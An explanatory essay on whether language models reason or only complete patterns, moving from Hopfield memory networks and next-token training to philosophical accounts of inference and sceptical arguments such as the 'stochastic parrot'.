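# Whether pattern completion in AI systems counts as reasoning

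## How a language model completes a pattern

A language model is a computer program that takes some text and produces words that could plausibly come next. Language models now hold conversations, write software and solve competition mathematics problems. Researchers and philosophers disagree about whether the models do this by reasoning or by completing patterns in a way that only resembles reasoning, and about whether a system that works this way can be intelligent. They disagree partly about what "reasoning" and "intelligent" mean, and partly about what happens inside the models.

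### Hopfield's memory

"Pattern completion" means producing the missing part of a pattern from the part that is given. The term had this exact meaning long before anyone applied it to chatbots, and the standard example is a memory. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, the physicist John Hopfield (1982) described a network of simple units that returns a whole stored item when given a large enough piece of it. His example was a library reference to a 1941 paper by Kramers and Wannier. The fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" might be enough to retrieve the full entry, and an ideal memory could also retrieve it from the misspelling "Vannier".

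Four units are enough to show the mechanism. Each unit holds the value 1 or -1. A number called a connection links each pair of units, and no unit connects to itself. The network stores the pattern (1, -1, 1, -1) by setting each connection to the product of the values of the two units it links. Units 1 and 3 both hold 1, so their connection is 1, and units 1 and 2 hold opposite values, so their connection is -1.

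Now present a damaged copy, (1, 1, 1, -1), in which the second unit is wrong. The units update one at a time. Each one multiplies the value of every other unit by the connection to it, adds up the results, and takes the value 1 if the sum is positive and -1 if it is negative. For the second unit the sum is

(-1)(1) + (-1)(1) + (1)(-1) = -3,

so it flips to -1 and the stored pattern is back. The other three units receive 1, 1 and -1 from the damaged copy, which agree with the values they already hold, so they would have stayed put even if their turn had come first. After the flip the four sums are 3, -3, 3 and -3, and nothing moves again.

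Larger networks of this kind also settle, as Dehghani (2026) proves in *Memory as an Energy Landscape*. The proof assigns each state of the network an "energy", calculated by multiplying the values of each pair of units by the connection between them, adding up the results and reversing the sign. A unit flips only when its value disagrees with its summed input, and each flip lowers the energy. In the example, it drops from 0 to -6. Because the number of possible states is finite, the flips must stop. The proof requires connections that are the same in both directions and units that update one at a time. It guarantees only that the network settles in some state, not necessarily the stored pattern. The pattern's mirror image, (-1, 1, -1, 1), also has energy -6, and a badly enough damaged copy of the pattern will settle there.

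The network stores several patterns by adding their connections together, which makes the patterns interfere with each other. In Hopfield's simulations with 100 units, five stored patterns were almost always recoverable. With fifteen, about half came back with fewer than five errors, and the rest drifted to quite different states. Hopfield put the limit at about 0.15 patterns per unit. Dehghani attributes a more precise figure, 0.138 for random patterns in a very large network, to later work in statistical physics. Even below the limit, the network has false memories. When Hopfield started a 30-unit network holding five patterns from random states, about 10% of the runs ended in stable states "of no obvious meaning". Dehghani explains that some false memories are blends in which each unit takes the majority value of three stored patterns.

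So completion in this exact sense is retrieval, and the network has failed when it produces something that nobody stored. Researchers still use the term this way. *Predictive Associative Memory* (2026) describes a partial or noisy pattern converging on the nearest stored one, and notes that such a network contains no paths from one memory to another. Hopfield tried to make his network produce sequences by adding connections that pushed it from each stored pattern towards the next, but sequences longer than four states proved impossible.

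### Continuing text that nobody stored

A language model produces sequences thousands of steps long, and most of them are new. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^50 possible ten-word sequences, so a sentence encountered in use will probably not appear in the training text. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) starts from this problem. The models it aimed to improve on counted which word tended to follow the previous two, and built new sentences by joining short overlapping pieces of old ones. They could not make use of the fact that "cat" and "dog" are used in similar ways.

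Their network assigned each word a vector, a list of numbers learned during training, so that words with similar roles ended up with similar vectors. Because small changes in the vectors cause small changes in the predictions, training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" also raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room" and many similar sentences, even if none of them were in the training data. In Hopfield's network, by contrast, a training example is a state that the network returns to.

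Today's models keep the task and the word vectors but change almost everything else, including the size. Hopfield's 30-unit network has 435 connections, while a large language model can contain more than one trillion adjustable numbers, according to *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Davour, 2024), the Nobel committee's popular account of Hopfield's prize. Training adjusts these numbers, called *weights*, which determine what the model computes. The model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its *context* is the text it takes as input when it produces the next token, and a *forward pass* is one run through the network, from context to prediction.

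Nearly all current language models use a neural network called a transformer. In a forward pass, the transformer turns each token of the context into a vector and then revises these vectors layer by layer. Its distinctive step is attention, in which each token's vector takes in information from other tokens in proportion to their relevance. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) give the example "The student chose the class because it was easy", where attention lets the vector for "it" draw on the vector for "class". To do this, the network computes a query vector for the token, compares it with a key vector for each available token, converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1, and uses these weights to average the tokens' value vectors. After the last layer, the network gives every token in the vocabulary a score and converts the scores into probabilities.

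This step is mathematically linked to Hopfield's memory. *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) showed that the attention formula is the update rule of a modern Hopfield network, which uses continuous values and a different energy function. This does not prove that language models retrieve stored training examples, because the "stored patterns" in the equation come from the tokens of the current context, while the training text influences the model through its weights. Dehghani adds that the match is exact only when keys and values are the same vectors, which is generally not the case in a transformer, and that a transformer runs once through a stack of different layers instead of repeating one update until it settles.

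What the model learns to output is a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far:

$$P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

Training compares these probabilities with real text. The measure of error, called the loss, is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \dots, \text{token}_{i-1})$$

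Suppose the training text reads "The cat is walking in", and that after "The cat" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.5. Given "The cat is", it gives "walking" 0.125, and given "The cat is walking", it gives "in" 0.25. With natural logarithms the three terms are 0.69, 2.08 and 1.39, and the loss is their average, 1.39. A model that gave four tokens equal probability at every step would have the same loss. Bengio and colleagues report this equivalent number of tokens, here four, as the *perplexity*. Training then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. If the changes raise the probability of "walking" to 0.25, the loss falls to about 1.16. "Sleeping" might have fit just as well, but training raises its probability only through other texts in which a cat sleeps.

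A program generates text by picking one token, either the most likely one or one drawn at random according to the network's probabilities. It then appends that token to the context and runs the network again, repeating this loop thousands of times for a long answer.

### From base model to reasoning model

Training on a very large body of text with this loss is called *pretraining*, and it produces a base model. Millière and Buckner call a base model a "completion engine", which continues text well but doesn't follow instructions reliably. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the text were an exam paper. *Post-training* is everything done afterwards to make the model useful.

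Most companies keep the details to themselves. The Allen Institute for AI published the whole process for one family of models, and Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe each stage. Pretraining ran on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. A further 100 billion tokens followed, selected to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then a stage with long documents. Three kinds of post-training came next:

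- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues training on example prompts with good responses. The loss is still next-token prediction; only the text is different.
- **Preference tuning** uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better than the other, and shifts the weights towards producing the better kind.
- **Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards** uses tasks whose answers a program can check.

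The last of these departs furthest from the original task. The model writes several attempts at a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, or runs the model's code against a set of tests, and assigns a reward. The update then makes the token choices in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less so. The model has no text to imitate at this stage, and the reward depends on the outcome of a whole attempt. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about such training runs, distinguishes this method from preference tuning, where the judge is a learned model of people's preferences instead of a program. If every attempt fails, all the rewards are zero and the update has nothing to strengthen. Verma's remedy is to give partial credit. The method also needs a program that can check the attempts. According to *Rewarding Better Thinking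 for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), it has become central to training models for mathematics and coding, whereas open-ended tasks often have no single path to a solution and no intermediate steps that a program could verify.

Next-token prediction still takes most of the effort. Training and evaluating the larger of the first Olmo 3 reasoning models took about 56 days, including about 47 for the base model. The training stages also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked-out solutions into the text used before post-training, and *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) moves reinforcement learning into that middle period too. "Purely pretrained" models, which people usually have in mind when they argue about mere text prediction, are becoming hard to find.

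Those worked-out solutions are examples of *chain of thought*, the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. For 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then give 408. The intermediate results enter the context, so later forward passes can use them. A single pass goes through a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row. Millière and Buckner report that writing out steps lets a model solve serial problems that it cannot solve in one pass.

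A *reasoning model* is a language model with extra training, largely reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) defines the term similarly. The term refers to how the model was trained and leaves open whether it reasons. The most advanced models now have this training. The Olmo team built two models from the same base, a Think model that writes out its steps and an Instruct model that responds faster because it answers directly.

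A language model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Hopfield's network, by contrast, could keep storing new memories while it ran, until overload made all of them irretrievable. With a language model, only the context changes from one conversation to the next, and it disappears afterwards unless an outside program saves it. Some critics count this against the intelligence of such systems.

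### Three meanings of "it only completes patterns"

Sometimes the remark describes the training task. In that sense it is accurate for pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, but not for reinforcement learning, where no given text supplies the next token. Even for a base model, the training task does not settle what the weights came to compute. Millière and Buckner call it a fallacy to infer from the task alone that a model can do nothing else.

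Other people use "pattern completion" to mean the outward act of continuing a text. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened its models to outside developers in 2020, it described them as returning a completion of any text they received, "attempting to match the pattern you gave it". A developer could show a model a few examples of a task and have it continue with the next one. In this sense every language model completes patterns, including reasoning models, because they all produce their output one token at a time, continuing the text so far. But this description is too broad to settle whether a model reasons. It also fits a person writing out a proof, who adds each line to the lines already on the page, and we don't treat that as evidence of how the person found the proof.

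The remark is stronger as a claim about retrieval, that the model stores examples and returns the nearest one, as Hopfield's network does. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the extreme case, a machine that holds a conversation by looking up each input in a gigantic table of prepared replies. Language models do reproduce some training passages word for word, but they don't work like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the models' capacity for memorising is bounded and that they produce text absent from the training data.

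Careful sceptics therefore make a subtler claim, that the models *interpolate*: they do well on problems sufficiently similar to their training examples and fail on problems for which the training data offer little support. One piece of evidence for this is that superficial changes to the wording of a task can make performance collapse. But the claim can't be tested until "sufficiently similar" is defined, because under a loose enough definition every success counts as interpolation. Once it is defined, testing the claim requires examining what trained models compute and how they perform on unfamiliar problems. Knowing the loss function and that the models produce output one token at a time is not enough.

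## What different definitions of reasoning require

What to look for in a model depends on how reasoning is defined. Suppose someone types "If the wug is blue, it floats. The wug is blue" and asks what follows, and a language model answers "It floats". "Wug" is an invented word, so the model is unlikely to have read anywhere that blue wugs float. The answer is correct and follows by what logicians call *modus ponens*, the rule that "if p, then q" and "p" together imply "q". Whether the model reasoned is harder to say, because philosophers, psychologists and engineers define reasoning very differently. Some would ask whether the model believes anything, and others would ask what happened inside it between the question and the answer. For many engineers, the correct answer would be enough.

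### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

The most demanding accounts treat reasoning as something a person does. In *What is inference?* (2012), the philosopher Paul Boghossian starts from a case with the same form as the wug example. He wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. He knows that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and he concludes that they are. He asks what makes this an inference and not just one thought after another.

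Under Boghossian's *taking condition*, a person infers only if she takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws the conclusion for that reason. To show that one thought can cause another without inference, Boghossian imagines a depressive whose thought "I am having so much fun" regularly causes him to think that there is so much suffering in the world. The depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first, because he doesn't regard the first as a reason to believe the second. A person who infers may still be wrong about whether her premises support her conclusion, since bad reasoning is still reasoning.

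The condition also explains some puzzling facts. A mathematician would be disturbed to learn that her premises only made her conclusion probable, while a scientist might not mind, because they took their premises to support their conclusions in different ways. An ordinary person also can't infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. Without the proof, she can't see the axioms as supporting the theorem, so Boghossian says that going straight from one to the other would not be an inference, even though the axioms and the theorem are true.

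On this definition, a model that answers correctly about the wug must also have some attitude to the two premises to count as reasoning. That attitude may not need to be belief, because *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (Boghossian 2018) also allows inference from suppositions, which suits an imaginary animal. The model must also take the premises to support "It floats", and must give that answer because it takes them that way.

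Asking a model for its reasons won't settle whether it reasoned. Boghossian rejects the idea that a person's reasons are whatever she would cite if asked. Her answer may be very good evidence of what moved her, but it doesn't make it true that one thought led to another. A language model will readily write "because the wug is blue", but it produces that sentence as a continuation of the text so far. The sentence is therefore weaker evidence than the same words from a person, unless there is independent reason to think it describes the process behind the answer.

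In the 2018 paper, Boghossian excludes machines. He argues that the inferences that matter in the theory of knowledge establish the premises as the thinker's basis for the conclusion, can be good or bad, and are the thinker's responsibility. He writes that we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, but at best hold their designers, builders or users responsible. If he is right, nothing we discover about how the model computed its answer could show that it made an inference. But this exclusion comes from his choice of definition. Boghossian says that it is up to us which notion we are interested in, and he grants that a simpler one, a transition that depends on the content of representations, may well describe what machines do. Someone could call that simpler process "inference" and still agree with him on every fact about the machine.

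Boghossian also admits that people making quick, automatic inferences don't seem to be aware of taking their premises to support anything. He argues that the taking is *tacit* in these cases, like the grasp of the rules for unlocking a phone after long practice. This makes the condition more realistic for humans but harder to apply to other systems. If people can take premises to support a conclusion without being aware of it, the absence of visible deliberation in a model doesn't prove that the model isn't doing the same. Part of Boghossian's evidence in the human case is that a person can always put "so" before her conclusion, but a system trained on human text will do that regardless of how it reached the conclusion.

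### The tortoise's regress

The taking condition faces a regress that Carroll presented as a joke in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). The Tortoise accepts (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. It does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, because it hasn't accepted that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept this conditional too. The Tortoise does, calling it C, but then asks why it must accept Z given A, B and C. That takes another conditional, D, and so on without end.

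A rule of inference can't work as one more premise, but the taking condition seems to turn it into one. Taking the premises to support "It floats" might mean believing that if those premises are true, the wug floats. But then getting from this belief to the conclusion looks like another inference, which would require another taking.

In 2012 Boghossian considered whether taking is a matter of following a rule, such as modus ponens. His example is the rule "answer every email immediately". To follow it, someone has to know what the rule requires, notice that an email has arrived, and conclude that she must answer it now. But that last step is an inference, so inference and rule-following would each depend on the other. Another option is that the person is merely disposed to behave as the rule requires. This stops the regress, but Boghossian thinks it also leaves out the taking, because one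 thought is again just causing another. He concluded that rule-following is probably a basic notion that nobody can analyse, and that reasoning may be as hard to fit into a scientific picture of the world as consciousness.

By 2018 he thought the regress had a solution, because a thinker can come to take premises to support a conclusion through an intuition that it follows, without inferring this from anything else. Taking the premises this way can then guide her without a further inference, just as a tennis player's standing intention to use her backhand if the ball comes to her left guides her stroke mid-rally without any reasoning.

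Other philosophers reject the taking condition. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious processes can't satisfy it, and concludes that we should give it up. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, grants that the condition is coherent but argues that it can't explain all the knowledge we ordinarily gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without it. According to *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), the condition is attractive only because it seems to explain why it is absurd to think "These premises are true, so the wug floats, but they give me no reason to think that it floats". The absurdity is similar to that of saying "It's raining, but I don't believe it is", which is known as Moore's paradox. The paper argues that a theory of inference should explain why the thought about the wug is absurd, and that Boghossian's theory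 fails to.

Because of the regress, any reasoner must at some point move from premises to a conclusion without consulting a further premise. So the fact that a language model's most basic steps simply happen doesn't show that it isn't reasoning. Boghossian could reply that a person's basic steps are still her own acts, whereas the model's are not, but the regress neither supports nor refutes that claim about agency.

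### Animals and children

Critics of the taking condition usually object that it demands too much intellect. Hilary Kornblith's example, which Boghossian discusses, is the piping plover, a bird that pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators away from its nest. Once it has learned that a particular animal is harmless, it stops pretending for that animal. A frog, by contrast, keeps snapping at metal pellets rolled past it. Kornblith says that the plover is reasoning because it combines new information with stored information on the basis of content.

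Boghossian answers that the depressive's thoughts are also linked by their content. He excludes animals because it is hard to see how they could have chosen to do otherwise, and the unconscious processing of the visual system because the person doesn't control it. But he includes young children, since a child who sees a friend's bicycle against a tree and concludes that the friend must be hiding somewhere else is reasoning, and we tell children not to jump to conclusions. The distinction between the child and an animal such as the plover is not very secure, and Boghossian is reluctant to put much weight on claims about minds that we understand poorly.

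Newen and Sreckovic point out in *Rethinking Inference* that several species succeed at nonverbal reasoning tasks. They therefore reject the assumptions that thought requires language and that inference requires explicitly following rules. If a definition of reasoning excludes the plover, a language model's failure to meet it reveals little about language models in particular.

### Reason as a judge of ends

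Another demanding tradition focuses on the purpose of reason. The philosopher Sasha Mudd recently defended it in an essay for the magazine Aeon, which the commentary site Science and Culture quotes at length. A computer scientist's description of intelligence as optimisation that improves with experience reminded Mudd of David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that reason is "the slave of the passions", meaning that desires supply the goals and reason only finds the means. Following Immanuel Kant, Mudd holds that people can also use reason to judge whether a goal is worth having, whether they can justify it, and whether pursuing it would treat others as mere tools, and that a rational being can act to bring about a future it has set for itself.

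A Kantian would need to know whether the system can assess its ends and set new ones. The wug question doesn't test this, because the user supplied the goal. Refusing a harmful request is ambiguous evidence, since companies train models to refuse such requests and the refusal may only reflect the company's ends. Mudd contrasts rational beings with mechanical ones, which are "determined by prior states". Training is a prior state, but so are biology and upbringing, so the contrast can't separate people from machines without an explanation of why human choices aren't also determined by prior states.

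Kantians can also accept that the model performed modus ponens. They would deny that being able to do so amounts to having reason.

### Steps that do not depend on content

Computational accounts focus on the process and don't require responsibility or awareness. The difficulty for them is distinguishing inference from mere association. Millière and Buckner begin with a distinction from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. A *content-specific computation* works only for the contents it was learned on. Examples are producing "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" and a network's learned link between certain pixel patterns and the label "dog". A *content-independent computation* applies the same procedure whatever the contents are. Modus ponens, for example, works the same way for statements about wugs, rain or the geometry of spacetime.

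An investigator would start applying this to the wug example by changing the words. If the model is given "If the dax is heavy, it sings. The dax is heavy" and concludes that the dax sings, and it keeps succeeding with strange combinations, this is some evidence that it uses a general procedure. If it does better when the conclusion is plausible, that would suggest it relies on associations, although people show the same tendency.

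The investigator has to change the logic of the prompt as well as the words, because the model might have learned only to repeat whatever comes after the comma in an "if" sentence. This trick works for wugs and daxes alike, so it doesn't depend on content, but it isn't modus ponens, because it ignores the second premise. The model would answer "It floats" even if the second sentence were "The wug is red". The investigator could, for example, use the prompt "If the wug is blue, it floats. The wug floats", from which a competent reasoner would not conclude that the wug is blue.

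### Bare inferential transitions

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, turn this idea into a stricter definition. They want a notion of inference that psychologists can use, including for unconscious thought, and they call the basic unit a *bare inferential transition*. A step from one mental state to another counts if it meets three conditions:

- Both states have a language-like format. A sentence has a correct division into parts, such as "bananas", "are" and "often yellow". A picture of a banana has no such division, because any piece of it still shows some piece of the scene.
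- A rule built into the system links the two states because of how their parts are arranged, whatever the parts are about, except for logical words such as "if" and "not".
- Nothing else intervenes to cause the step.

The second condition requires more than regular behaviour. A designer could build a system that always goes from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet". The system would follow a rule, but the rule is about rain and streets, so the step isn't an inference in this sense.

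Some of their evidence comes from an experiment by Reverberi and colleagues, which uses nearly the same control as the altered wug prompts. Participants saw a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds. The experimenters then flashed p for 50 milliseconds, hidden between other images so that nobody consciously saw it. This made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had mentioned both. An association between p and q should ordinarily work in both directions, so the result suggests that people apply modus ponens without being aware of it.

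Inference and association also differ in how they change. If you learn that bananas are really red and that an elaborate prank had fooled you, you stop inferring that a banana is yellow. An associative link between bananas and yellow would weaken only after repeated experience of one without the other. By this standard, a model that inferred its answer should withdraw it as soon as it is told that the first wug sentence was a misprint, without retraining.

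Carroll's regress doesn't arise here, because the rule is never a premise. A rule is "built in" if, other things being equal, whenever a state fits the first part of the rule, the system will produce one that fits the second. A language model's trained weights could in principle meet this condition, even though engineers use "architecture" to mean the layout of the network before training.

The phrase "other things being equal" makes the definition hard to test. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, how well a system does on a given occasion. They say that a mind can contain a rule and still break it most of the time, as long as the lapses come from interference by another system or from a lower-level fault, such as one caused by a blow to the head. A defender of language models could therefore attribute any wrong answer to interference,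 while a critic could attribute any right answer to a lucky association. Deciding between them requires finding out what caused the particular answer.

Their definition also leaves open whether the logic of the mind is a respectable one. On a literal reading, the copying trick might therefore qualify, since it responds to the form of the sentence and ignores the subject matter. Millière and Buckner close this gap in their summary by requiring rules geared towards preserving truth.

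Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also offer their own version of taking. A logician might believe that modus ponens is invalid while her mind applies it anyway. She would then make the bare transition without endorsing it. Most people would be disposed to think "the wug is blue, therefore it floats", and this disposition makes the step a *rich* inferential transition. A rich transition need not be conscious either. Evidence that a language model makes one would have to include some internal representation of one fact supporting another, which the printed word "therefore" doesn't establish.

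### The lowest bounds of inference

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's requirement of a language-like format would exclude animals that think in other ways. In earlier work on the "lowest bounds" of rational inference, Cameron Buckner aimed to include them. As Millière and Buckner describe this kind of view, the representations can be rich maps or models of a situation, and the rules needn't be rules of logic. An animal can make a practical inference by judging that its situation resembles others of a certain kind, using rules of thumb that suit its environment. The plover that recognises a harmless visitor is a plausible example of this.

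Under this definition, the model could count as reasoning about the wug without an inner sentence or a rule of logic. It might represent the prompt as one more case in which a stated condition holds, because the prompt resembles other such cases in the relevant way. Its steps must follow general procedures that are sensitive to the structure of its vectors, not just activate memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. An investigator would still need to rule out memorisation and the copying trick, but could accept a much looser mechanism than modus ponens.

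On this definition, pattern matching and reasoning are no longer opposites, since recognising the right kind of similarity is one way of reasoning. A critic who says a model "only matches patterns" would have to add that it matches the wrong ones, such as the wording of a problem when only the structure matters.

*Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* goes further and rejects the sharp division between association and inference. It describes a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language. Where a step falls on the continuum depends on the kind of system, the stored information the step draws on and the tasks its output serves. On this view, it may not be possible to classify the wug answer simply as reasoning or not.

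### Reasoning as a kind of task

In machine learning, "reasoning" is often just the name for a type of problem. Researchers give models tests of logical, commonsense or analogical reasoning, and count a model as reasoning well if it scores well. By this definition, the wug answer is one correct item, and the only remaining question is whether the model gets enough other items right.

Defining reasoning by score lets developers compare models and measure progress without first settling what a belief is, but it also makes it easy to shift from one meaning of "reasoning" to another. A reasoning model's chain of thought is also called a "reasoning trace", and Millière and Buckner note that people often describe these models as carrying out a slow, deliberate, content-independent process. A high score doesn't establish that the models work this way. A low score wouldn't rule it out either, because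 a system that has the general procedure can still misread a question.

### Millière and Buckner's verdict

Millière and Buckner conclude that whether language models reason depends on both the definition of reasoning and disputed evidence. They call the case for reasoning under the demanding definitions "somewhat tenuous". The main difficulty is whether the models have beliefs. If they have no beliefs or intentions, they have nothing to revise in response to reasons, and these definitions exclude them immediately.

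Whether AI models have beliefs is unsettled. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a belief-like state should track the truth, be consistent with the model's other such states, be readable by the same method across different subjects, and guide what the model produces. Current methods can't establish that a state meets all four conditions. In one test, classifiers trained to detect true statements from a model's internal states did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, apparently because they had picked up something that merely accompanied truth in the training examples. This is a failure of the classifiers and doesn't prove that the models have no beliefs. Cappelen and Dever argue instead that if a model plainly answers questions, we are justified in ascribing to it the beliefs and intentions that answering involves. Even if they are right, a model would still have to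 meet Boghossian's requirement of responsibility.

Millière and Buckner find "increasingly suggestive" evidence that language models can meet the requirements of the computational accounts "in principle, if not in practice". Small transformers trained on formal tasks have learned content-independent procedures, but in models trained on ordinary text, knowledge about the world can override such a procedure. The experiments with small transformers show that this type of network can learn to do what Shea's distinction calls for, but not that a particular chatbot did so when it answered the question about the wug. Its correct answer could have come from a general procedure, the copying trick or some mixture of the two.

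## Whether the training task or the behaviour alone settles the question

Two popular arguments about whether language models reason are meant to settle the question without any study of what goes on inside the models. Sceptics argue that a system trained to predict the next token can't be reasoning, while people impressed by the models argue that a system must be reasoning if it answers as a reasoner would.

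### "It only predicts the next token"

The sceptics' argument usually comes as a slogan. Written out, it needs three premises:

1. Training adjusts a language model only to predict the next token.
2. A system does nothing beyond what training adjusted it to do.
3. Predicting the next token is not reasoning.

Together these premises imply that language models don't reason. The first is true of base models but false of models that have gone through reinforcement learning. The third rests on a confusion between a task and a way of doing it. Someone who has to guess what comes after "17 × 24 =" will do best by multiplying, and she is still multiplying even if she calls the result a prediction.

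The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Millière and Buckner call the mistake behind it the *redescription fallacy*, which treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The standard counterexample is natural selection, which shaped the human brain by favouring survival and reproduction. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a blog essay, points out that people doing a maths problem aren't thinking about reproduction, and that a monk with a brain shaped by this process can take a vow of celibacy.

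Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, compare the slogan that language models just predict the next token to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which treats genes as the only things that natural selection acts on. Organisms do pass on genes, but biologists can't explain which genes spread without also studying whole organisms and how they develop. Similarly, a language model does produce its text one token at a time, but this doesn't explain the differences between a model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, yet the first can answer questions about pitchers of the 1970s and can't explain how to whisk an egg.

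The three philosophers also argue that a product can gain a new function when its makers adapt it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers added colours and moulds for children. People use WD-40 as a lubricant, but its makers designed it to displace water and seem never to have adapted it for lubrication, so the philosophers say it is still just a water displacer. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because companies train them further to answer questions and give advice.

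This second argument is weaker than it looks because it shows what a product is for, while the dispute is about how the product works. WD-40 loosens a rusty bolt whatever its makers intended, and a model whose purpose is to answer questions might still do so by retrieving stored answers. The comparison with evolution is also limited. It shows that a system selected for X may do more than X, but natural selection also produced frogs that keep snapping at metal pellets. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, compares the usual description of language models to calling a river "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain why the river forms its particular drainage system.

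Facts about a model's design can still prove specific limits. Millière and Buckner mention mathematical bounds on what transformers can compute under various constraints. Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the probabilities a next-word predictor states about the world must be inconsistent, so someone could offer it a set of bets that it is certain to lose. But ideal rationality is a very high standard. People often judge "A and B" more probable than A alone, which exposes them to the same kind of bet, and psychologists don't conclude that people can't reason.

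### The octopus and the parrot

A more serious version of the sceptical argument is that text alone leaves out what words refer to. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020) made this case in *Climbing Towards NLU* with a story about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is good at spotting statistical patterns. After a while, it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

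Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) later gave the idea its best-known name in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which describes language models as stitching together word sequences by probability without reference to meaning. Millière and Buckner note that the main concern was meaning, not rote memorisation, although people often take "parrot" to mean that the models repeat their training text. A system could produce entirely new sentences and still be a parrot in the paper's sense.

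The octopus has had no contact with bears and has seen no text about them. Language models have had no contact with bears either, but they have been trained on a great deal of text about bears, sticks and self-defence, and a current chatbot will readily give advice about all three. So the octopus's failure in the story doesn't show that text is insufficient, although Bender and Koller can still say that the chatbot doesn't know what its advice is about.

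Whether that matters for reasoning depends on the definition. It matters a great deal on Boghossian's account, because a thinker can't take premises to support a conclusion if they mean nothing to her. It matters less on the computational accounts. A person can work out that the wug floats without knowing what a wug is, though she does know what "blue" and "floats" mean.

Researchers also disagree about whether the models' words are meaningless. Millière and Buckner describe a reply by Mandelkern and Linzen, who apply Saul Kripke's theory of names. On that theory, a speaker who knows almost nothing about a person can still refer to them, because her use of the name belongs to a chain of uses that goes back to the person. Language models might inherit such chains from human text. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) answer that literal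 meaning requires certain intentions, which the models can't plausibly have. This disagreement is mostly about the theory of meaning, so further tests of the models won't resolve it by themselves.

### Reasoning only about words

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, turn the point about words into an argument about rationality. They argue that thinkers are rational by nature, so if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational. But they also argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT doesn't think.

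Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out the argument about evidence in *How LLMs Might Think*. A rational subject makes mostly correct inferences, and an inference is correct if the premises entail or confirm the conclusion. All of ChatGPT's evidence is about words. If it concluded that bananas are yellow because "yellow" often follows "bananas are", it would confuse a fact about the word "bananas" with a fact about the fruit. Stoljar and Zhang accept that ChatGPT's conclusions, like its evidence, might be about words. It could then infer correctly, but it would be reasoning only about words.

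This argument has two problems. First, facts about what people write are often good evidence about the world, since people tend to write that bananas are yellow because they have seen bananas. Historians rely on documents in much the same way. Second, the argument assumes that a model trained on text can represent nothing except text. A person's knowledge of the visible world starts from patterns of light on the retina, yet her beliefs are about tables and trees. Whether a model's internal states are about more than words depends partly on what it has learned, and Millière and Buckner say the argument loses force if those states can represent the world.

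Gottlieb and colleagues attack a different premise by arguing that an irrational thinker is still a thinker, because making bad inferences is a way of making inferences. A maths teacher who finds a mistake in a student's proof doesn't conclude that the student inferred nothing. But they think that language models, if they think at all, only associate and don't infer. They count a step as associative if only non-rational interventions can change it, and they claim that this is true of every step a language model makes.

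If a model passed the misprint test from Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, the result would count against that claim, because what changed the model's answer would look like a reason.

### The appearance of explanation

*What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) examines *abduction*, which is reasoning from an effect to a likely cause. Someone who comes home to a wet lawn and supposes it rained is reasoning abductively. Language models often seem to do the same. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might suggest a weak battery or thickened oil and then settle on the battery.

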